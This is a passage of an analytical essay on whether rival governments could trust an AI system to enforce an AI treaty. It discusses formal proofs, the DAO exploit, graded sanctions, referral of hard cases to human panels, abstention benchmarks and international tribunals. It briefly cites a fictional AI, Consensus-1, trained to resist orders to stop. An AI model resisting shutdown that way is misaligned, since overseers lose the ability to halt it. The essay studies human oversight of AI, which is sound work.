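A proof covers every possible input, including those nobody thought of, whereas after 750 clean tests the rival knows only that bad rulings are rare among cases like the ones it tested. If the governments prove that the enforcer can't cut the power unless a meter shows more than 10^27 operations, that limit will hold even in an entirely new kind of crisis, whatever the enforcer has learned in training. This one property can be validated in advance, and the fifth premise is false for it.

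The hard part is choosing properties worth proving. Omohundro says that the method works for any constraint that can be stated precisely, but that stating the rules of whole fields this way will take enormous effort. AI could translate existing manuals and textbooks into formal language, which makes a text roughly four to ten times as long. AI systems can already write difficult proofs that such checkers accept, so finding the proofs may not be the main obstacle. But a translator of the treaty would have to pick one meaning for "training run", and if the translator were an AI, its own disposition would determine which meaning it picked. Governments whose diplomats could read the formal language could at least examine the translation before signing.

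A proof also applies only to the readings the system receives. If an attacker tampers with the meter, the enforcer may cut power to a data centre that obeyed the treaty, even though the proof is correct. This is a serious weakness in a crisis that begins with a cyberattack.

Proving that the enforcer acts *only* when a condition holds does not show that it will act whenever the condition holds, so the rival would want a second proof of that. An enforcer that satisfied both proofs would be completely predictable, but it would also be the kind of automatic device that Leskelä considered credible and inflexible. For example, if the meter was over the limit, it would cut the power to the leader's defences even during an attack on hospitals.

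### The DAO theft

Omohundro's proposal generalizes smart contracts, programs that carry out an agreement automatically, usually by moving digital money. Such a program has to specify a response to every situation. In 2016, investors put about $150 million worth of the cryptocurrency ether into The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on the Ethereum network. Under the fund's published terms, its code prevailed over any ordinary-language description of it.

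The fund's code paid out a withdrawal before it reduced the investor's recorded balance. In June 2016, someone wrote a program that repeatedly requested another withdrawal between those two steps and drew out about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than 50 million dollars. The code had carried out each step as written. In an anonymous letter, someone claiming to be the attacker argued that the withdrawals were therefore legitimate. Most people involved called it theft, because everyone understood that investors were supposed to withdraw only their own share.

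Formal proof could have prevented this. The rule that nobody can withdraw more than their balance is easy to state precisely, and the code would have failed a check against it. But someone would have had to think of requiring that rule, and the next loophole might have violated a different expectation that nobody had written down.

The users also had time to respond, because the fund's rules held the money for several weeks before the attacker could spend it. After a heated argument, most of them adopted a new version of Ethereum's records that moved the money to a contract from which investors could recover it. A minority kept the old version because they believed the code should stand, and the two networks have been separate ever since. The governments in the treaty example could not easily split like this, and a power cut would take effect at once.

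### Reversible and graded sanctions

The DAO's holding period greatly reduced the losses from the error, although it did nothing to improve the code. The governments could likewise limit the enforcer's powers so that its mistakes do less harm. The enforcer might begin with a public finding, then demand the computing records, then stop the agents from exchanging updates for 48 hours. It could impose heavier measures, such as cutting a data centre's power, only if the breach continued. Finke mentions another possibility from the literature, in which states hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and can withhold them to halt development. An enforcer could hold a key that stopped only new training and left existing systems running.

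Reducing the loss from each bad ruling can greatly reduce the testing needed. The rival can tolerate a rate of bad rulings up to V/(N × L), where V is the treaty's value, N is the number of unforeseen crises and L is the loss from each bad ruling. With V = 1 and N = 5, reducing L from 50 to 1.5 raises the tolerable rate from 0.4% to about 13%. The required claim would then need 23 clean tests instead of 750. Untested kinds of crisis would also matter less. If they made up 10% of all crises and the enforcer ruled badly in every one, 750 clean tests would still bound the overall rate of bad rulings at 10.36%, which is below the new threshold.

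Formal proof is better suited to limiting sanctions than to defining breaches. A rule such as "the enforcer never disconnects a data centre for more than 48 hours in any month" refers only to the system's own commands and a clock. The governments could prove that the system obeys it without agreeing on what a training run is, and the limit would hold however the enforcer interpreted the treaty. A government would then know the longest that any ruling could disconnect one of its data centres, even though it still could not predict how the enforcer would rule.

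A command may have permanent effects even if engineers can reverse the command itself. Closing a switch restores power, but it doesn't bring back a patient who died during the outage or undo the theft of a model. The 48-hour limit is therefore safer for some facilities than for others, and the drafters would have to predict which.

Weaker sanctions also don't reduce the harm from a wrongful acquittal. If the enforcer mistakenly clears the leader, the rival's loss comes from what the leader's agents have learned. Suppose half of all bad rulings are wrongful sanctions that set the rival back 1.5 and half are wrongful acquittals that set it back 50. The average loss is then 25.75, and the tolerable rate of bad rulings is only about 0.8%, which is twice the original figure rather than more than thirty times it. The 13% figure applies only if the treaty limits the damage from both kinds of mistake.

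Weak sanctions make even correct rulings less useful. If the leader gains 10 from a breach and loses 2 from the sanction, the breach still benefits it. Finke assumes that, without the ability to halt another state's AI development, the parties would comply mainly to protect their reputations. If weak sanctions cut the treaty's value to the rival from 1 to 0.3, the tolerable rate falls from 13% to 4%. That is still ten times the original threshold, so weakening the enforcer's powers is worthwhile in this example. It stops being worthwhile once the treaty's value has fallen by the same factor as the loss from a bad ruling.

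Graded sanctions recover some of the deterrence. Suppose the penalty starts at 1 and doubles every two days while the breach continues. A mistaken first step imposes a penalty of only 1, but a leader that persists for ten days incurs 31 in total, more than three times what the breach was worth. However, these penalties grow too slowly. The 5,000 agents became much more capable within a few days, when the leader's penalties would have totaled only 3. A steeper schedule would deter the leader better but would also punish an innocent state sooner.

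The parties could limit the harm from a wrong acquittal by making the leader's gains reversible too. The treaty might let the agents keep learning during the attack if the leader stores a copy of their earlier parameters and restores it afterwards. Inspectors could check the restored parameters against a digital fingerprint. The reversal would be incomplete, because the leader's engineers would remember what they had seen and any software the agents had written might survive elsewhere. The leader would also have a reason to claim that the attack was still going on.

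## Whether referring hard cases to humans closes the gap

Even an enforcer with mild sanctions has to decide whether the leader's 5,000 agents are conducting one training run. The governments could have it refer such cases to a human panel instead. According to the fifth premise of the argument for doubt, the rival would still depend on how the enforcer is disposed to interpret the treaty, because the enforcer would choose which cases the panel sees.

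### From doubt to a ruling

Escalation has six steps. The enforcer recognises that the treaty does not clearly settle the case of the agents, and it pauses instead of ruling. It then sends the panel a file on the case. In the meantime an agreed default applies, such as letting the agents keep defending the networks but not exchange updates. The panel rules, and the enforcer complies.

If the enforcer doesn't recognize that a case is doubtful, it won't refer it to the panel. If it does refer the case, the pause for review may still help the leader, whose agents became much more capable within days. A leader that wanted a few more days could make its conduct as puzzling as possible to prompt a referral.

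The panel also depends on the file the enforcer gives it. Suppose the enforcer reports 5,000 processes of 4 × 10^23 operations each and leaves out that they share updates. The panel will then correctly answer the easy question of how to treat separate processes, but it won't consider the actual case. Both governments could add their own submissions, but this takes time, and the default favours one of them meanwhile.

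Complying with a ruling also requires interpretation. If the panel rules that agents which exchange updates "continuously" are conducting one run, the leader may have them exchange updates once an hour, and the enforcer must decide whether the ruling still applies. The enforcer must also tell a real ruling from a forged one sent during a cyberattack. An enforcer trained to resist orders to stop, like the fictional Consensus-1 in *AI 2027*, would still have to obey the panel if it gave such an order.

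### When to act and when to refer

In machine learning, selective prediction means answering only when confidence in the answer is above a threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer wrong answers and more referrals. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the best threshold from c, the loss from referring a case, and w, the loss from acting on a wrong answer. A system that is right with probability p loses (1 − p) × w on average by acting, so it should refer the case whenever p is below 1 − c/w. If the loss from a wrong ruling is fifty times the loss from a referral, the enforcer should refer every case in which it is less than 98% likely to be right.

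The rule works only if the system's estimate of p is accurate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on tasks such as predicting whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking. They told each model how accurate a prediction was likely to be, and calculated the accuracy at which the model would refer half its cases. This was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano. Two other models were so cautious that the calculation gave more than 100%. When the models weren't told the likely accuracy, they overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the combinations of model and condition.

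Training corrected most of this. After fine-tuning on examples that worked through the downsides of each choice, a small Qwen model chose correctly almost every time, even on a type of task left out of its training. But the examples relied on an accuracy figure given in the prompt. When the prompt didn't include one, the model made up a figure, and its score fell to about 84%. The governments could give the enforcer a figure from its test results for an ordinary dispute, but they would have none for a crisis unlike any they had tested.

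### Whether a system can learn what is new

The enforcer could instead flag a case because it is unfamiliar, even when it is confident of the answer. Out-of-distribution detection aims to do this. A detector learns only from familiar cases and must later distinguish them from kinds of cases that its training data did not include.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when a system can learn to distinguish new cases from familiar ones. They consider a set of situations, each consisting of a distribution of familiar cases and a distribution of new ones. Detection is learnable if a single training method approaches the performance of the best available detector in every situation in the set as the number of familiar examples grows. The extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves that no method can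 do this if the set includes every possible situation.

One reason a detector can fail to pick out the cases humans should review is that new cases can look like familiar ones. Suppose the leader disguises a new kind of training so that its meter readings match those of ordinary business. The detector must then either flag ordinary business too or miss the disguised training. Which choice produces fewer mistakes depends on how common the disguise is, and that can't be learned from familiar examples.

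A dispute that differs from all 4,000 of the enforcer's training disputes may belong to a new kind, or to a familiar kind that the examples happened to miss. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that detecting new kinds of cases can remain impossible even if they never overlap with familiar ones and the method may use as many examples as it needs.

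They also prove that detection can work if every new case lies more than a known distance from every familiar one. A detector can then accept whatever falls within that distance of a dot and flag the rest, and with enough dots it will accept nearly all the familiar cases. This may help explain why detectors work reasonably well in practice despite the theory. Fang and colleagues likewise find that detection is learnable for images when the new ones differ clearly from the familiar in content and style, but they warn against expecting one method to work everywhere.

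The enforcer would probably flag a treaty crisis that is very different from every known case, such as a dispute over computers made of living tissue. The 5,000 agents are much closer to ordinary cases, since they run on ordinary chips, learn by an ordinary method and each stay far below the limit. Only their sharing of updates is unusual, and the detector would have to treat that as important to flag the case. Whether the sharing matters is a legal question about the treaty, so the enforcer would already need good judgment in a novel case to recognise that this one is novel.

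A case can also have unfamiliar facts without being legally doubtful, or the reverse. A single run of 10^29 operations on a new type of chip would be unprecedented but plainly a breach. Fuller's memorial truck was an ordinary vehicle under a clear rule, but it was doubtful whether the rule applied. An enforcer that referred only cases with unfamiliar facts to the panel would refer the chip case and decide the truck case itself.

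### How often models hold back

Older models were poor at declining to answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, such as a request for a dog's drug dose that omitted the dog's weight. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than small ones, and training for reasoning made abstention 24% worse on average. Some models expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models had an internal representation of whether a problem was solvable but often failed to say when it wasn't.

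The best current models do much better on questions of fact. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall, when Gemini 4 Argon failed to give a correct answer, it gave a wrong one only 4% of the time and otherwise declined or answered only in part. An enforcer that behaved this way would seldom invent a clause, but it could remember every clause and still not notice that none of them fits the case.

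A legal experiment comes closer to that problem. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) gave models passages from American court opinions that cite an earlier case, and asked them to pick from a list what the earlier case had decided. In 1,670 of 5,314 items, Demir replaced the correct entry with a similar one from another case, so that the right answer was "none of these". Six text-generating models picked a wrong entry in 38% to 86% of those items. These were mostly cheap models on low reasoning settings, so an enforcer should do better.

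Demir also tested four "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, picked a wrong entry in 30% of the items that had no correct entry, but it also rejected 26% of the items that had one. Every text-generating model rejected less than 8% of the items that had a correct entry.

Stronger models have trouble with the same distinction. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 194 questions about Arctic research at high reasoning effort, once with the correct answer among the options and once without it. Removing the answer made the models abstain only about 5 percentage points more often on average. Astra, a version of ChatGPT, showed the largest increase, from 63% of questions with the correct answer present to 74% without it. An enforcer that behaved like Astra would refer most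 of the settled cases to the panel and still decide about a quarter of the unsettled ones itself. However, the option to abstain was not worded to mean that the other answers were wrong, which may have made the models' choices harder to interpret.

*DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 40 return requests written so that Amazon's published policy would not settle them, each with ten simulated customers. The models could refer cases to a human, but referred only 16% of them. All four reached the same outcome in 4.2% of scenarios. GPT-4.1 agreed with itself on about 70% of repeated runs and GPT-OSS-120B on 29%, so chance can affect whether a case reaches a human. A shop has good reasons to settle complaints without a supervisor, and an enforcer trained to refer doubtful cases would refer more of them. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) points out that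 human employees deal with gaps in a policy by asking a supervisor or drawing on their knowledge of the institution, and that AI agents lack both, though a panel would give the enforcer a supervisor.

Models can also be too cautious. *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025) found that models often answered "unknown" when asked to confirm that one case had overruled another, even when the text was explicit.

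Engineers could combine systems to recognize hard cases better. When Demir accepted a text-generating model's answer only if a decision model chose the same one, the number of wrong citations fell by half. The treaty could similarly require a referral whenever two differently trained systems disagree, or whenever a probe inside the enforcer detects uncertainty that its ruling omits. Neither measure helps if both systems confidently misread the case in the same way. In Gur-Arieh and colleagues' example of an ambulance in a park that bans vehicles, a judge would set out competing definitions before choosing one, but a probe would detect no uncertainty in a model that goes straight to one definition.

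### What the steps add up to

Suppose the enforcer flags 90% of novel cases for the panel and misjudges 20% of the rest, and the panel rules too late in 15% of the flagged cases. The enforcer then misjudges 10% × 20% = 2% of all novel cases, and the default applies in 90% × 15% = 13.5%. The panel rules in time in 76.5%, and the enforcer rules acceptably on its own in the remaining 8%.

| Assumptions | Misjudged by the enforcer | Settled by the default | Decided by the panel in time |
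|---|---|---|---|
| 90% flagged, 20% of missed cases misjudged | 2.0% | 13.5% | 76.5% |
| 98% flagged, 20% of missed cases misjudged | 0.4% | 14.7% | 83.3% |
| 90% flagged, 60% of missed cases misjudged | 6.0% | 13.5% | 76.5% |
| 62% flagged, 20% of missed cases misjudged | 7.6% | 9.3% | 52.7% |

The panel is late in 15% of flagged cases in every row. The last row uses the rate at which the best text-generating model in Demir's experiment recognised that the correct answer was missing.

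An enforcer that misjudged 20% of all novel cases without a panel would misjudge only 2% with one, so the rival should want the panel. But 2% is still five times the 0.4% that the rival could tolerate if a bad ruling did damage worth fifty times the treaty's value. If the treaty limited the damage from every kind of mistake, the rival could tolerate 13%, which is well above 2%. Referral and weak sanctions therefore work better together than either does alone.

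The enforcer probably misjudges more than the assumed 20% of missed cases. It misses a case because it mistakes a novel case for an ordinary one, and the same misunderstanding is likely to affect its ruling. In the third row, where it misjudges 60% of missed cases, three times as many novel cases go wrong.

The default settles many more cases than the enforcer misjudges, and its share grows as the enforcer gets better at recognizing hard cases, unless the panel also becomes faster. The rival can at least read the default before signing and decide whether it is acceptable. The panel's rulings are harder to foresee. If the rival found 5% of them unacceptable, that would affect another 3.8% of novel cases.

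Needless referrals could make the panel late more often. Suppose the enforcer handles 200 settled disputes a year and wrongly refers 26% of them, as Jev did with questions that had an answer. The panel would receive 52 unnecessary files a year, or one a week, and the file about the 5,000 agents would have to wait its turn unless someone recognized that it was urgent.

The treaty could also let either government demand a referral. Each government would then depend less on the enforcer to recognize doubtful cases, because it could take a missed case to the panel itself. But a government that expects to lose will demand a referral whether or not the case is doubtful, so the treaty would have to limit the number of demands. It would also have to delay sanctions long enough for a government to make one, which would give a guilty state more time.

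### Panels that states have built

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had a body for questions its text left open, the Standing Consultative Commission, where American and Soviet delegations met privately in Geneva, usually twice a year. The commission had no neutral members and could decide only what both governments accepted. It worked when both wanted clarity, as in 1978, when it clarified what counted as testing equipment "in an ABM mode". The later talks on separating permitted defences from limited ones took about four years.

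The commission could not settle an accusation that one side denied. When the United States raised the Krasnoyarsk radar there in 1983, the Soviet Union said it was for tracking objects in space. The Soviet foreign minister admitted in 1989 that the radar violated the treaty. A six-year delay was tolerable because the radar was unfinished, but the leader's agents would need only days.

The World Trade Organization had a stronger body, the Appellate Body, whose neutral members could rule against a government without its consent. It had seven seats, and each appeal needed three members. Every member state had to agree to each appointment, so the United States could block new ones. It did so, complaining that the judges had created obligations nobody had accepted and had overrun their 90-day deadline. In December 2019 the terms of two of the last three members ended, leaving too few to hear appeals.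 A state that lost at the first stage could then keep the ruling from becoming binding by filing an appeal that nobody could hear.

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes attaching a tribunal to the treaty. A question that was new in one crisis would then have an answer in the next, because the tribunal would already have ruled on it. The enforcer would still have to decide which earlier ruling a new case resembles. The WTO's experience suggests that the drafters should worry at least as much about how the tribunal's seats are filled as about how it reasons.

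### Machine advice and human judgment

A panel that receives the enforcer's analysis may simply agree with it despite contrary evidence, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had people monitor a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. People with the aid missed problems it failed to mention and followed its wrong advice even when instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it. In Iraq in 2003, an American Patriot battery's computer classified a British jet as an incoming missile, and the crew fired, killing both airmen.

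Stanislav Petrov's decision is evidence that referring hard cases to humans can help. On 26 September 1983, he was on duty at a Soviet command centre when a satellite warning system reported the launch of five American missiles. Petrov doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, knew that the system was new, and had no confirmation from ground radar. He reported a false alarm. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for missile launches.

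These cases are compatible, because Petrov had independent reasons to doubt the warning and distrusted the system that gave it, whereas the people in the flight experiment had an aid that had usually been right. A panel that had watched an enforcer rule well for ten years would be in a similar position to the people in the experiment. It would be least likely to challenge the enforcer the first time the enforcer misread a crisis. Petrov's good judgment is also weak evidence about other officers' judgment, and he later suggested that colleagues with purely military training might have reported an attack.

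The treaty could make a sound decision more likely by having the panel record a provisional view before it reads the enforcer's analysis, and by giving it separate access to the meters and witnesses. Both measures take time, and a rushed panel would be tempted to skip them.

### Getting the veto back

The leader offered an enforcer because its own promises would lose their value as it grew stronger. If the enforcer has to refer doubtful cases to a panel that the leader can block, the rival must again rely on those promises. The leader could avoid enforcement by making a breach look doubtful and then withholding its vote.

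MIRI's draft treaty shows how easily such a panel can arise. It puts the agreement under an Executive Council that begins with the United States and China, and MIRI argues that the agreement is more flexible if fewer parties are needed to change it. That makes sense for updating technical limits, but in a dispute between the two members, a council that needs both votes can't rule against either.

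Members from third states are the obvious remedy, and hostile governments have accepted them before. Iran and the United States set up a claims tribunal in 1981, after the hostage crisis. Each appoints three of its nine members, and the other three come from elsewhere, so neither government's appointees form a majority. The tribunal has disposed of thousands of claims, and American claimants received payment from an account holding Iranian money, though in 1984 two Iranian members physically attacked a Swedish member. But most of the tribunal's cases concerned money and contracts, and the leader in an AI race could put far more pressure on third states than either government could in a commercial dispute.

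A deadline would limit obstruction. If the panel had not ruled within, say, 72 hours, the default would become the ruling. But a government that prefers the default would then have a reason to delay the ruling, by submitting thousands of pages or withdrawing its panel members. The treaty could let the remaining members continue without them, and it could name an outside authority to fill empty seats, which would have prevented the WTO's problem.

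A neutral majority, automatic appointments and a default that does not reward delay would remove the leader's veto. But the rival would have to accept third-state judges whose rulings it can't foresee either.

### Nobody validates human judges either

One reply to the whole argument for doubt is that states create courts even though they cannot establish beforehand how a human judge will rule in an unforeseen crisis. If the rival can accept such judges, it seems unreasonable to refuse an enforcer for the same reason. The enforcer also has an advantage, because the rival can question a frozen copy of it before signing.

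The reply is right that the rival should not demand certainty, but states have been much less willing to trust judges with their security than it implies. Fewer than half of UN members accept the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states. Of the five permanent members of the Security Council, only Britain does, and in 2017 it excluded disputes about nuclear weapons unless the other four also consent to the case. Those are the disputes most like the one between the leader and the rival.

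Judges at the International Court of Justice are also partial in ways that states know about. *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?* (Posner and de Figueiredo, 2005) found that judges voted for their own country about 90% of the time. When their country wasn't involved, they tended to favour states of similar wealth, and there was weaker evidence that they favoured states with similar political systems. A government can see a judge's nationality and allow for it, and each judge has only one of fifteen votes. An AI enforcer might well be fairer, but if it is biased, the rival may not know in which direction.

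Human courts change gradually as judges are replaced. Judges on the International Court of Justice serve nine-year terms, and elections fill a third of the seats every three years. Replacing an AI enforcer changes every future ruling at once, and both governments would have to agree on the replacement and repeat the testing. Changing every ruling at once is an advantage if they have found a fault, since one repair corrects every copy, but the government that benefits from the fault can refuse the repair.

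Shared errors also make several bad rulings more likely. Suppose the rival expects five crises and a 2% chance of a bad ruling in each. If different panels of judges err independently, the chance of at least one bad ruling is about 10%, and the chance that all five are bad is negligible. If the 2% is instead the chance that the enforcer has a flaw that makes it rule badly in every crisis, the chance that all five are bad is 2%. The average number of bad rulings is the same in both cases, but a country might not survive five bad rulings even if it could survive one.

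Human rulings can also be slow. Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in April 1984 over its support for armed rebels, and the court gave its final judgment in June 1986. In that time both governments could negotiate, present new evidence or prepare for defeat. The United States stopped taking part after the court accepted the case, withdrew its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction, and vetoed a Security Council resolution that called on it to comply with the judgment.

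Critics usually cite that record against international courts, but it also helps explain why states accept judges they can't predict. A government that finds a judgment intolerable can refuse to carry it out and bargain over the consequences. If the AI enforcer makes an equally bad judgment, the government learns of it only when the sanction takes effect.
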